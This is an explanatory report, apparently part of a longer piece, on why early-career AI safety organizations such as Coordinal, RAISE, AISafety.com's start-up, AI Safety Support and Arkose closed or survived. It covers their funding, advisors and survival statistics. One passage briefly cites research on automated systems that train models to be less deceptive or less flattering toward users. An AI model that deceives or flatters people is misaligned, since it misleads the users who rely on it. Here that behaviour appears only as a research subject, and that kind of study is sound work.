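Mehta argued that a grant too small for the job may do more harm than good, because it keeps founders going without letting them finish. More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors. The rest would have paid two people at most about $5,200 a month each for six months, which is very little in the San Francisco Bay Area. So the grant was too small for a platform with two salaried founders. But Mehta admitted that he had been too frugal early on, and $30,000 was enough for his best result, so the size of the grant was a problem mainly because the plan was so large.

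His claim that he tried to do too much is better supported. He was running an organization, doing research engineering and building cloud systems, often alone and while raising money. He estimated that hiring people for all this would have cost nearly $1 million a year. The workshops, the supervision tools and the two parallel products all took time away from the research platform. He wondered whether he should have taken a personal grant instead of founding an organization. That would have spared him the paperwork, but he would still have had to find a funder.

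Mehta also regretted building for himself and showing the work to almost nobody. Yet in its application, Coordinal had promised that researchers would test the work within three months, and had proposed convincing a small group of them before expanding. When a funder who saw an early version told Mehta that the interface needed to be much better, he started on a web app and its cloud systems, which gave him more to build but did not get the work in front of more researchers.

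His broadest lesson is that outsiders struggle to build safety tools that AI companies would not build anyway. Claude Code overtook the software he had written in early 2025, and later gained features much like another of his tools. Researchers connected to Anthropic also began automating alignment research directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI systems that devise ways of training models to be less deceptive or less inclined to flatter users, and reported large improvements across ten kinds of failure. Anthropic described automated research as "already practical" for problems where a computer can score the outcome, and released a test environment for one such problem. These developments leave less room for a small outside group, although none of them is the general platform Mehta had in mind. The founders knew in 2025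 that many companies were building research agents. They expected better models to improve their product and did not consider that the same models might make it unnecessary.

When fundraising, Mehta refused to estimate how much his work would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because he thought such numbers were meaningless. He later decided that ego had been part of the reason and that he probably should have made the numbers up. A commenter disagreed with this lesson, arguing that invented numbers are arbitrary and that this is a perfectly good reason not to produce them. Mehta replied that one potential funder had turned him down specifically because he had no estimates, and that funders need some way to compare projects. He restated the lesson as being willing to compromise when the money makes success much more likely.

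The commenter was right about the numbers, and Mehta was probably right about that funder. But estimates would not have addressed Coefficient Giving's objection to his research experience. A published study using his own software might have, and it would have given other researchers a reason to try the software.

He said he should have trusted his instincts about his co-founders, separated sooner or worked alone from the start. This advice is the hardest to check because he did not explain what went wrong, so readers can't judge whether the signs were clear at the time. Working alone would have spared him two separations, but he blamed his exhaustion partly on doing everything himself.

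An official advisor might have told Mehta to drop the platform and run the experiments. Coordinal's application named no advisor, and he did not mention one in his account. He had help from the incubator and the accelerator, and occasional comments from funders, but apparently nobody senior who met him regularly and knew the whole plan. He also handled the company's taxes, payroll and contracts himself. Coordinal's only known plan for an operations hire was a half-time post in the budget that Coefficient Giving turned down.

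## Four earlier closures and the reasons given

Four groups closed before Coordinal did, and someone involved in each publicly explained why. RAISE built an online course on AI safety. The AISafety.com start-up automated office work in the hope of learning about language models. AI Safety Support helped people enter the AI safety field, and Arkose tried to interest experienced machine-learning researchers in AI safety.

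Of the four, only the AISafety.com start-up set out to do alignment research, and it spent most of its time on business software. The other three taught or supported researchers. The closures are therefore evidence about founding and funding an organization, but very little evidence about which research agendas last. RAISE closed in 2019, when much less funding was available than there was for Apollo Research and Timaeus in 2023.

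### A course built in spare time

Toon Alfrink was a bachelor's student in the Netherlands when he started RAISE, short for Road to AI Safety Excellence. The idea came from a local group of readers of LessWrong, a discussion site that carried much of the early writing on AI risk. The field had only about 100 researchers at the time, according to LessWrong's *Road To AI Safety Excellence*. Alfrink's group thought universities would not give the subject enough attention, so it decided to make the field easier to enter.

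RAISE's founder had 10 to 15 hours a week for the project, no dedicated co-founder and no connections to funders. In *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), he wrote that he had not understood much of the technical side of AI safety, and called the attempt "downright quixotic". He had far less preparation than the founders of Apollo or FAR.AI, who had published research before they started.

Alfrink at first relied on volunteers to write the course. More than 80 people signed up, but most did not turn up consistently, and after nine months they had finished one pilot lesson. RAISE asked for donations in *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity* so that it could work more professionally. The money it raised paid for about one full-time post at a low wage. RAISE never had more than two months of runway, so Alfrink spent nearly all his time on fundraising and administration and had little left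 to review the lessons others were writing.

About a year in, he moved the project to the EA Hotel, a house in northern England that gave people working on charitable projects cheap or free accommodation. RAISE could then support about four full-time people, and it had a first version of the course fairly soon after. RAISE launched with two series of lessons. One, which the team wrote by summarizing research papers, taught inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system works out what someone wants by watching what they do. The other taught Paul Christiano's proposal for building more capable AI systems in steps that people can supervise, and it mostly adapted articles he had already published.

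A major research organization, which asked Alfrink not to name it, then stopped its experimental funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI later helped manage, rejected a grant application. Alfrink asked what version of RAISE would be worth funding and was told that the aim was good, but the course was not progressing well enough to justify more work on it. He also got a tentative offer of a personal grant to step back and think about what the field needed, but declined it for career reasons. Someone else in the field told him that AI safety already had plenty of low-quality research and needed better work more than it needed more people.

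RAISE stopped in June 2019 after about two years. Alfrink became a software developer at a Dutch government bank.

### A start-up overtaken by better models

Søren Elverlin was a software developer who had founded a Danish AI safety association in 2016 and ran a long-lived reading group, according to *About us* on AISafety.com. He did not feel competent to work directly on technical alignment, so he looked for another way to contribute and learn. Although he had work experience, he fits the definition of an early-career founder because he was new to research.

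*Retrospective* (Elverlin, 2023) describes in detail his plan to automate business tasks for companies using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, in exchange for data for alignment research. Elverlin was most interested in tasks that GPT-3 could not do. Suppose a customer asks whether a product can arrive by a certain date, and it would arrive slightly late. A human clerk may notice that the order would be very profitable and bend the usual procedure. Elverlin's team could not get GPT-3 to do this. He suspected that such failures occurred because language models in general could not reason strategically, which would have affected estimates of when they might become dangerous.

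In November 2021 he gave the company a 20% chance of success. He invested about $55,000 of his own money, took no salary and paid his three colleagues modestly. The LTFF added $50,000, after he estimated a 60% chance of failure in the application. That implies a 40% chance of success rather than 20%, but he may have made the two estimates at different times or meant different things by success. The total of about $105,000 was slightly less than Coordinal raised.

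In spring 2022 a personal contact helped him win a customer, a large company that paid $1,300 a month for a tool to check Word documents. The customer was very satisfied, but the work produced none of the data he wanted. Both sides saw it as a trial for a bigger project, in which the software would sort incoming email and pass tasks to the right people.

Elverlin had strong moral objections to speeding up AI development, so he kept the start-up as quiet as he could. That made it considerably harder to raise money and find customers. His team also shrank. The first contract made the role of Robert Miles, who had earlier lectured for RAISE, redundant, and another member left half a year later for a PhD. Elverlin and his remaining colleague then found that they knew less than they had thought about the login and cloud systems the bigger project needed. They hired freelancers, with mixed results.

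The customer's own automation department then started a competing project. The manager responsible for the purchase put off a decision for a month, and Elverlin correctly concluded that he had lost. Microsoft was meanwhile preparing to build language models into Office, which would have made it hard for a tiny company to earn a profit. When he tried GPT-4, the results suggested that the failures he was studying came from GPT-3's limited abilities rather than anything deeper about strategic reasoning. He stopped in mid-April 2023, after 18 months.

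One reader of the retrospective suggested that the team could have done the customer's work by hand before building the service, to find out whether anyone would buy it. Elverlin thought this might have been possible if he had warned the customer to expect slower results, and that the company could then have failed sooner. But doing the work by hand would have tested only the business. The research question depended on how a better model would behave, and he could not learn that until OpenAI released one.

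AISafety.com still exists as a website that lists resources for people interested in AI safety. Elverlin leads it, with the equivalent of 1.25 paid staff and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The original start-up counts as closed because the current project does different work and, apart from Elverlin, has a different core team.

### Waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund

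AI Safety Support, led by JJ Hepburn, gave one-to-one advice to people trying to enter the field. It also ran a newsletter and an online chat group, and offered free health coaching and fiscal sponsorship. By July 2022 it had received $425,000, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and FTX's charitable fund had each given $200,000, and EA Funds, the body that runs the LTFF, had given $25,000.

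The organization's future had been in doubt well before that. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), a report on the LTFF's grants, listed $25,000 for six months of Hepburn's salary. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the explanation for the grant, said that AI Safety Support had an "unclear future" and that the grant would support Hepburn whatever happened to the organization. Hubinger thought Hepburn was doing good work, would also suit other operations jobs, and needed time to decide what to do next. The explanation did not describe Hepburn's earlier career, so it is hard to say whether he was an early-career founder in the sense used here.

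FTX's collapse in late 2022 removed the source of almost half of that $425,000. AI Safety Support applied to the LTFF again and ran out of money while it waited for an answer. In July 2023 Hepburn made the closure official, calling it an indefinite pause in case somebody else wanted to restart it. He said he was burned out as well as out of money. He was not looking for offers, because even with full funding he would not have wanted to lead the organization through another round of fundraising.

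A few days later Hepburn learned that the LTFF had delayed its decision because it was short of money. If his application had been below its normal standard, it would already have rejected him. This information would have helped him a few weeks earlier, when he was talking to a donor who could pay for a whole year. The donor had hesitated because they assumed that the LTFF had plenty of money and that its delay must reflect some private concern about Hepburn's work.

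The fund's figures are consistent with Hepburn's explanation. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it accepted 37.4% of applications and paid out $12.16 million, about $760,000 a month, according to its payout report for the period. Over the next eleven months, according to its next report, it accepted 19.3% and paid out about $490,000 a month. Weaker applications could explain some of the lower acceptance rate, but the fall in payments also suggests a shortage of money. The median response time in the earlier period was 29 days, so very long waits were not typical.

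The fund was also changing its leadership. EA Funds announced that it was separating from Open Philanthropy and that the LTFF's chair, who had taken a job at Open Philanthropy, would step down over the following months. Nobody has said whether these changes slowed the decision on AI Safety Support.

### What Hepburn did next

Hepburn already had another organization, Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. According to Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, it began in 2022, and its 2022 tax filing lists him as president. AI Safety Support had also offered fiscal sponsorship, so Ashgro continued a small part of its work.

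Most of AI Safety Support's other work ended. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro* describes a program under AI Safety Support's initials that gave researchers subsidized health care from someone who understood their field. Participants thought it had worked, but it stopped when the money ran out. AI Safety Support therefore counts as closed, though less completely than RAISE.

Ashgro's revenue rose from $75,000 in 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024. Most of this money was for the projects it sponsored. Ashgro pays for its own operations mainly by keeping a percentage of their grants and donations, and each percentage point was worth about $42,000 in 2024. Hepburn had given up on AI Safety Support because he did not want another round of fundraising. At Ashgro, the projects do most of the fundraising, and its income grows when they raise more.

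One of those projects was Timaeus. In a client testimonial in Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland praised Hepburn's team for its knowledge of nonprofit operations. Ashgro also sponsored Robert Miles's YouTube channel. So some of what Hepburn learned at an organization that closed probably helped others that kept going, which a count of closures would not show.

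### Arkose's 311 calls

Arkose was a nonprofit that held one-to-one calls with experienced machine-learning professionals who might move into AI safety research. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, or about 16 a month. It found 179 of them by emailing researchers who had papers at three leading machine-learning conferences and seemed most likely to benefit. Its closing announcement covers the calls and the search for funding, but not the founder's career or the budget, so Arkose is better evidence about how funders behave than about inexperienced founders.

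Arkose's main result was that 78% of the participants who gave feedback said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of participants gave feedback. If that share applies to all 311 people, about 162 answered and about 126 said yes, which is 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. The true share could be higher, since some people who gave no feedback may also have found the call useful, but people who liked a call are probably more willing to fill in a form.

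Participants also answered immediately after the call, when they could report only what they intended to do. One reader of the announcement asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research. A funder would probably have wanted to know the same thing, because a short list of people who had changed jobs would be stronger evidence than a high approval score.

In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work and to several smaller ones. None gave it enough to continue, and most offered little or no explanation. Arkose could only guess that funders feared that approaching senior researchers clumsily would put them off AI safety. It had little money left and did not know what to change, so it closed instead of redesigning its programme in the hope of winning funding.

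A general shortage of money explains Arkose's closure less well than it explains AI Safety Support's two years earlier, because Coefficient Giving was sharply increasing its spending by the time Arkose closed. The funders may have doubted Arkose's results or its team, or preferred other projects. Another reader thought the data looked good and that no other organization was doing this work, and regretted that outsiders could learn so little about the refusals.

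### Separating the work, the money and the founder

When founders explain a closure, they tend not to distinguish between the work no longer being worth doing, the money stopping, and their own exhaustion. Alfrink gave all three reasons in one sentence, saying that he had no money left, had come to think RAISE mattered less than he had believed, and was tired.

A large grant on its last day would probably have kept Arkose open, because it still believed in its work and gave lack of funding as its only reason for closing. AI Safety Support would also have needed a new leader. Elverlin's was the clearest case of work that was not worth continuing. A grant might have given him time to find another customer, but GPT-4 had already answered his research question.

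RAISE's closure is harder to classify. Funders stopped supporting it because they thought the course was not good enough, and by the end Alfrink partly agreed. But the course may have been weak because RAISE was short of money. With two months of runway, Alfrink was always fundraising and couldn't check the lessons that funders then judged him by.

Exhaustion is similarly linked to the other two causes. Hepburn's long wait for a decision probably added to his exhaustion, and he had no successor ready. Coordinal's founder, by contrast, burned out before Coefficient Giving turned him down.

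Each cause needs a different remedy. Arkose needed money, or at least a reason for each refusal. AI Safety Support needed to know why the LTFF's answer was late, and a second person able to lead the organization. Elverlin needed a quicker way to learn that his idea was wrong. He also said he had done a disproportionate share of the work despite having a team of four, which he thought should have warned him. Alfrink had no dedicated co-founder. In the last three organizations, one person running out of energy was enough to put the whole organization at risk.

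### How reliable the founders' explanations are

Alfrink changed his mind about why RAISE had failed. In 2019 he told his former self to start with a network, expertise, savings and some proof of ability. In November 2021 he added a note comparing RAISE with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course from Cambridge that was going well. He was surprised to conclude that the main difference was the reading material, rather than money or senior staff. The Cambridge course used existing material, whereas RAISE had written its own.

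The second explanation is probably better, because Alfrink could compare his project with one that worked. It is still incomplete, because RAISE was already using existing material for a good part of its course, with one of its two series mostly adapted from Christiano's articles, and funders were not persuaded. When a reader asked why the project had seemed a good idea, Alfrink said that he had underestimated how much work a course takes, that he had been too impressed by talk in Berkeley that transformative AI was 15 years away, and that each step towards a bigger project had felt logical at the time. He then admitted that he was not very good at knowing his true motives, so his explanation of why he made these choices deserves less trust than his account of what happened.

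Elverlin began his retrospective by blaming rapid progress in language models and the usual difficulties of start-ups. He gave more weight to the lost customer in his longer account, and he called finding customers his weak point. His opening explanation is accurate but gentler on him. He also admitted that he should have expected obstacles of some kind, although he could hardly have predicted each one.

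Sympathetic outsiders can be less reliable than founders about why an organization closed. One commenter on AI Safety Support's closure believed that lack of funding was the entire reason, though Hepburn had already said it was only part. He mentioned burnout when readers pressed him for more. A founder's first public statement may leave out the most personal cause, and people who liked the project may then blame its funders.

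Founders also have practical reasons to be careful about what they say, since they may need the same few funders again or want a job at an organization that turned them down. Arkose, by contrast, had reason to present its results well because it was inviting others to try similar outreach. These incentives don't mean that any of the four accounts is false, and the founders volunteered facts that made them look bad.

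### The funders' side

Funders publish much less about refusals than about grants. The LTFF explains in its reports why it backed particular people but gives little more than a percentage for the applicants it rejected. This protects applicants from public criticism and saves the fund's time. It also means the only public explanation of a refusal usually comes from the rejected applicant.

The LTFF was small when it rejected RAISE. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in 2021, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it held three rounds a year in 2019 and 2020, each with roughly 50 applications and about $450,000 to give away. Even at $30,000 a person, RAISE's team of four would have used more than a quarter of the money in an average round. The fund could have thought RAISE quite promising and still have had better uses for the money.

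The fund was also involved in three of the four cases. It rejected RAISE, paid for nearly half of Elverlin's start-up, and kept AI Safety Support waiting after supporting Hepburn in 2021. So the cases reflect one fund's judgement and finances more than the opinion of the whole field.

That fund is now closing. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explained that its managers had decided to step back and thought that donors had trusted them personally to spend the money well. EA Funds launched a replacement in August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund*. The new fund has a full-time team and promises to make grants early and quickly and to tolerate failure, because EA Funds expects a lot of new philanthropic money and thinks there are too few organizations to use it. Faster decisions would have helped Hepburn, but he mostly asked for better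 communication, which he thought funders could provide even if they didn't decide faster. That would also have helped Arkose, which received refusals but rarely learned the reasons.

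## How many new alignment organizations survive

No one seems to have published a survival rate for new alignment organizations. When Kidd helped fund a study of what AI safety organizations achieve, he wrote on Manifund that he knew of very little public work of that kind. Training programmes report how many founders they have produced, and several people have listed the organizations in the field, but neither group tracks closures well.

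### Founders from MATS and Catalyze Impact

While raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd wrote that MATS had 446 alumni after three and a half years, and that 10% of those from before 2025 had founded AI safety organizations or teams, such as Apollo and Timaeus. That is fewer than 45 people, since the 446 include alumni from 2025. The number of organizations is probably lower still, because some alumni founded one together and a "team" may belong to a larger employer. The 10% would also include founders whose organizations later closed, so it can't be used to work out how many survived.

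It is unclear how MATS arrived at the 10%. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, a response rate of about 28% if it contacted all 446. It warned that participation was voluntary and that engaged, successful alumni were heavily overrepresented. Someone whose organization had just failed would have had less reason to reply.

The percentage was lower in a smaller MATS group, the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension, which gives participants extra months of research after the main programme. By December 2024, MATS had recorded one of them, or about 3%, as a co-founder, and about six had not found work. The lower percentage is consistent with the higher one because this group had finished only a few months earlier, and many founders start later than that.

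According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Catalyze Impact, the incubator where Coordinal's founders met, produced 11 organizations from more than 200 applicants in its first programme, in the winter of 2024–25. Catalyze Impact announced at the time that several had already received some money. By spring 2026, it put its total at about 15 and said that most had raised six- or seven-figure sums.

In *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, Catalyze had set a stricter target, which was for at least 30% of its organizations to raise more than $1 million within a year. "Six or seven figures" covers everything from $100,000 to almost $10 million, so outsiders cannot tell whether Catalyze met this target. Coordinal closed despite raising a six-figure sum, $125,000.

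Catalyze Impact reported on Manifund that participants in the first programme estimated it had saved them about 11 months. This estimate reflects how useful they found the programme and doesn't show whether their organizations will last. None of the 11 organizations can count as durable before about the start of 2028, when the oldest turn three.

### Lists that leave out closures

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, is the most useful list because it has a column for the year of closure. It covers 70 technical organizations with 645 full-time-equivalent staff. Three have a closure year, although the accompanying text gives the number of active organizations as 68, which would leave only two closed. The three are the technical research arm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a professor's research group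 at New York University, none of which was a small organization run by newcomers.

Excluding one duplicate, the list has 53 organizations dating from 2021 or later, of which only the New York group has closed. A closure rate of 2% over almost five years would be extraordinarily low for any kind of new organization, so the list is probably missing closures. It omits Elverlin's start-up and Coordinal, which was still operating at the time. Arkose and AI Safety Support are missing from both this list and a companion list of 45 non-technical organizations. Neither did research, but the technical list includes MATS, which mainly trains other people.

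The list has gaps partly because of how the author built it. He used an AI search tool to find organizations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. This works reasonably well for an organization that is still hiring, but a closed one may no longer have a website.

The same analysis estimates that the number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year. This is net growth, so it does not show how many closed. A field that grows from 50 organizations to 62 may have added 12 and lost none, or added 22 and lost 10.

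Other lists have similar limits. In a November 2025 comment under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd put the number of organizations promoting AI safety at about 150 but did not estimate how many others had closed. The "Graveyard" section of *Appendices to the live agendas*, which accompanied a 2023 overview of the field, lists abandoned research ideas rather than closed organizations. It includes Redwood's interpretability work, with a question mark, although Redwood itself was still running.

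Many closures are also hard to see, because an abandoned project can look the same from outside as one working privately. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to find every organization in the field for MATS. The researcher kept finding websites with a statement about the importance of AI safety, a contact address and no sign of later activity. He named one as an example, then heard that it might be working quietly.

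Financial records don't reliably show when a group has closed. A group with a fiscal sponsor has no legal entity of its own to dissolve, and its spending appears in the sponsor's accounts. If the two members of such a group take other jobs when their grant runs out, they have little reason to announce the closure, and there may be no public record of it.

MATS planned to publish the results of its 2026 search later that year. The results should give a much better count of the organizations operating that spring, but MATS would have to repeat the search a few years later to learn how many lasted.

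### A small count from 2022

An older list, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022), summarized 24 groups and projects in August 2022, with rough sizes and, for most, start dates. We can follow these groups forward from that date, and the list was written before anyone knew which would last.

This count includes independent organizations or research groups that started in 2021 or later and had at least one early-career founder among their leaders. It excludes six university groups, three companies that build large AI models, four groups that started before 2021, and three entries that were one person's work or a single project. Of the remaining eight, three had well-established founders (the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Aligned AI and Encultured), which leaves five in the count.

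The table compares their sizes in August 2022 with those in the September 2025 list. Both sets of numbers are outsiders' estimates.

| Group | Started | People in 2022 | People in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | March 2022 | 7–10 | 5 technical, 5 advocacy | Durable |
| Conjecture | Late 2021 | About 20 | 10 | Durable |
| FAR.AI | By July 2022 | About 9 | 15 | Durable |
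| Redwood Research | 2021 | 12–15 researchers | 10 | Durable |
| Team Shard | Spring 2022 | 4–6 | Not listed | Unclear |

Four of the five lasted at least three years, and none is known to have merged. FAR.AI was active in July 2026. The evidence for the other three is about a year old, so it doesn't show whether they were still open in late 2026. Any that have since closed still count as having lasted, because each had already passed three years.

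Two entries, Conjecture and Team Shard, are doubtful. Conjecture's Connor Leahy had helped lead EleutherAI, so he may not count as an early-career founder. Team Shard was a loose group of researchers studying how training gives AI systems their values, and it may never have had a payroll. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* estimated in 2023 that four people were working on Team Shard's ideas, but the team is missing from the 2025 list. Four of the five organizations lasted if Team Shard is treated as closed, and all three lasted if both doubtful entries are excluded.

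The rule also excludes METR because in 2022 it was still a project inside ARC. Its founder, Beth Barnes, might have qualified as early-career, and METR had about 31 staff by 2025. Counting it would raise the survival rate slightly.

The three groups with established founders did no better. ARC, with four people, and Aligned AI, with two, were still on the list in 2025. Encultured was making a video game in 2023 and is missing from the 2025 list. Three groups are too few to show that experience makes no difference.

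Five groups are also far too few to estimate a survival rate reliably. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for four survivors out of five would run from about 28% to more than 99%.

Thomas and Eli could include only groups they had heard of, so the groups were not a random sample. Redwood and Conjecture already had millions of dollars by then. Elverlin's deliberately quiet start-up, then about nine months old, is not in their table, and adding it lowers the result from four out of five to four out of six. Other groups may have started and closed without either writer hearing of them.

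Gavin's overview adds some groups that appeared after August 2022, whose outcomes are less certain. Apollo lasted and Timaeus merged. Orthogonal, a theoretical research group led by Tamsin Leake, shrank from about three people in 2023 to one in the 2025 list. An interpretability start-up led by Jessica Rumbelow had five people and expected millions from private investors, but it is not on the 2025 list. It may have closed or moved into work that the list's author did not count as AI safety.

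An organization's absence from a list is weak evidence that it closed. For example, Ought, an older nonprofit, had ten employees in August 2022. In September 2023 it moved most of them to Elicit, a new public benefit corporation that makes research software, and Elicit later raised $22 million. Neither Ought nor Elicit is on the 2025 list, but most of Ought's staff had kept working together. It is debatable how much of their work was still alignment research.

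### How survivors can mislead

Suppose 20 groups start and 15 of them have advisors. Five survive, and four of those had advisors. Someone who studies only the survivors will find that 80% had an advisor and may conclude that advisors keep organizations alive.

But 11 of the 15 groups that closed also had advisors, which is 73%. The full table shows how small the difference is:

| | Survived | Closed | Survival rate |
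|---|---|---|---|
| With an advisor | 4 | 11 | 27% |
| Without an advisor | 1 | 4 | 20% |

If one of the four advised survivors had closed, the survival rates for groups with and without advisors would both be 20%. Advisors were common among survivors mainly because they were common among all the groups.

The same five survivors could also be consistent with advisors mattering a great deal. If only five of the 15 closed groups had had advisors, four out of nine advised groups would have survived (44%), compared with one out of 11 of the others (9%). The proportion of survivors with advisors would still be 80%, so distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how many of the closed groups had advisors.

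Adding a few closures to the comparison may not help. Suppose that, in the original example, only three of the 15 closed groups ever explain what happened, and that none of those three had an advisor. An observer would then know of eight groups. All four with advisors would have survived, compared with one of the four without. The overall survival rate would appear to be 63%, when it was 25%.

Looking mainly at successes is reasonable for some purposes. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its regranting, because a funder expects most of the benefit to come from a few grants. If one grant is worth more than the whole programme cost, a donor may not mind that many others failed. But a founder deciding whether to leave a job has only one organization, so the failures matter much more to her.

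### Later founders had more money available

Survival rates also depend on when a group started. Groups founded in 2021 and 2022 had to raise money after FTX collapsed, while those founded in 2024 reached their second year as AI safety funding was growing quickly. If more of the 2024 groups last, their founders were not necessarily better prepared.

The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3% after April 2023. If a group applied twice and the decisions were independent, its chance of at least one grant would have been 61% at the earlier rate and 35% at the later one. Real decisions are not independent, because a funder that saw a weakness in the first application may well see it again. Even so, the same group could easily have survived in one period and closed in the other.

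By 2026 conditions had improved for many applicants. Manifund expected employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to donate large sums and thought there were too few good projects to fund. Only months earlier, Kidd had complained that funders sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organizations. More generous funders could keep a weak group open past its third year, and it would then count as durable even if its research had achieved little.

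Even if easier funding lowers the proportion of organizations that close, the number of closures may rise, because easier funding also encourages more people to start organizations. If funders support 40 new organizations instead of 10 and the proportion that close falls from half to a third, closures rise from 5 to about 13.

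## Advisors, money, focus and experienced staff compared

The table covers the seven groups that set out to do alignment research. An "experienced manager" is someone who had already helped run a company or other organization.

| Group and start | Founders' experience | First-year money | Funders | Advisors at launch / after a year | Scope at launch | First experienced manager | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
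| Apollo Research, May 2023 | Published alignment researchers | At least $2.4 million | Seven | None / three | One problem, several kinds of research | Chief operating officer, by month 2 | Durable |
| FAR.AI, 2022 | Doctoral students and a new PhD | At least $1.5 million | Unknown | Only its own leaders / unknown | Several researchers' projects | Unknown | Durable |
| Timaeus, August 2023 | Two physics graduates from start-ups and finance, a doctoral student and a mathematics professor | About $600,000 by December 2023 | At least five | Two / unknown | One theory, six-month test | A co-founder, from the start | Merged in 2026 |
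| Redwood Research, 2021 | A physics PhD and a software engineer turned researcher | About $10 million | Mainly one | Senior researcher on the board, dates unknown | One large project | Unknown | Durable |
| Conjecture, late 2021 | Leaders of an online research group and of a software company | About $10 million | Several investors | Unknown / unknown | Several agendas | A co-founder, from the start | Durable |
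| Coordinal, early 2025 | A new PhD and a researcher with three years' experience | $125,000 | At least three | None named / none mentioned | Research platform and planning tool | None | Closed in 2026 |
| Elverlin's start-up, November 2021 | A software developer new to research | About $105,000 over 18 months | Two, including the founder | Unknown / unknown | One question, attached to a business | Unknown | Closed in 2023 |

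The $10 million figure for Redwood comes second-hand from Apollo. A group with an "unknown" entry may have had an advisor or an early hire, so the table is better evidence that a group survived without something than that a closed group lacked it.

### What advisors provided

Apollo got through its first nine months without an official advisor, so a new group can manage without one. In its October 2023 launch announcement, Timaeus listed the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and David Dalrymple as outside advisors. It did not say how often they met the team, so they may not meet the definition of an official advisor used here.

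Advisors can criticize research, introduce founders to useful people, or vouch for them to donors. Redwood could get advice from Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt but still made early mistakes. Christiano had also proposed one of Redwood's first projects, and someone who proposes a project is badly placed to tell the team to drop it. Coordinal apparently had no senior critic and took on too much, but Apollo had no official advisor when it started projects that were too large, and it survived.

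Founders need advice on running an institution as well as on research. A commenter on Timaeus's announcement, apparently Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician behind its research agenda, said he had plenty of experience supervising students and running an academic group, but called building a scientific institution "a next-level problem". He wanted to meet people who had managed scattered research teams or had balanced basic research with product development. Timaeus's two advisors were researchers, as were the three that Apollo found later.

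Introductions do not distinguish the survivors, because they also helped Coordinal find money and Elverlin win his customer.

Endorsement may have mattered more. According to Manifund (2025), public comments from Hubinger and Ryan Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The dates are consistent with this. Timaeus said in its Manifund application that it had already applied to SFF, Manifund's regrantors provided their money from August 2023, and SFF gave $455,000 later that autumn. But Manifund made this claim while raising money for its regranting programme, and SFF might have liked the application anyway. Kidd also gave $10,000 to Coordinal, which won nothing from SFF, so his support was not enough on its own.

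A group seems to benefit from advisors who criticize its research, but it doesn't seem to need them to survive. Advisors who vouch for the group may do more to keep it open, though the only good evidence for this comes from Timaeus.

### The amount, the sources and the runway

Timaeus and Coordinal began with similar sums. Hoogland's account on Manifund shows donors gave $144,650 to Timaeus's first project, and Coordinal started with $125,000. Redwood started with about 70 times as much as Timaeus. The size of the first grant doesn't distinguish the groups that lasted from those that closed, although Redwood's wealth let it survive mistakes that would have closed a group with less money.

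The difference in funding between Timaeus and Coordinal appeared within a few months. Timaeus had raised $599,700 by the end of 2023, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. Coordinal never won a large grant. Redwood, Apollo and FAR.AI all received further money from Open Philanthropy after their first grants. These later grants explain very little about why the groups survived, because any group that lives on donations needs another grant to stay open. The funders' reasons for giving again matter more.

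The number of funders is also a poor guide to which organizations lasted. Redwood depended almost entirely on one funder. Apollo had seven, but about 60% of its early money came from Open Philanthropy. Coordinal had at least three donors but still closed.

Having more possible funders can also mean waiting longer for money. Manifund uses the term "funder chicken" for when each funder saves its own money and waits for another to pay. One reader replied that they recalled some SFF grantmakers saying they were less likely to support a project they expected Coefficient Giving to fund. That recollection matches Apollo's complaint in 2023. If funders behave this way, a group with two possible funders may be less secure than it looks.

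Some of the groups that lasted had short runways. In February 2024, Timaeus had enough money to last until October and was paying well below the normal rates for AI safety research. Later that year, in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to extend its runway from six months to about a year. The proposal raised $80,680, or 12%, and the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and SFF provided the rest of what Timaeus needed. Apollo averaged nine months of runway during part of 2024.

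RAISE never had more than two months of funding, and its founder had little time for anything but fundraising. The cases suggest that a group needs about six months of funding to do useful work between fundraising rounds, but they don't show that it needs years. Mehta thought he needed at least 6 to 12 months at a stretch without thinking about fundraising. Apollo's leaders didn't have that freedom either.

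Administrative help from a fiscal sponsor is more closely associated with an organization's survival than the amount of money it had. Apollo, FAR.AI and Timaeus all began under a sponsor, whereas Mehta handled his company's payroll and taxes himself. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn wrote that he had worried about operations before starting Apollo but no longer did, because good operations staff and outside help were available.

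Conjecture lasted without a sponsor, so sponsorship isn't necessary. Sponsors also choose whom to help. Rethink Priorities supported only a small fraction of the projects that approached it, so a sponsored group may already have been stronger than most. Sponsorship probably saves founders time, but not everything a sponsored group achieves is due to its sponsor.

### A single question or an early result

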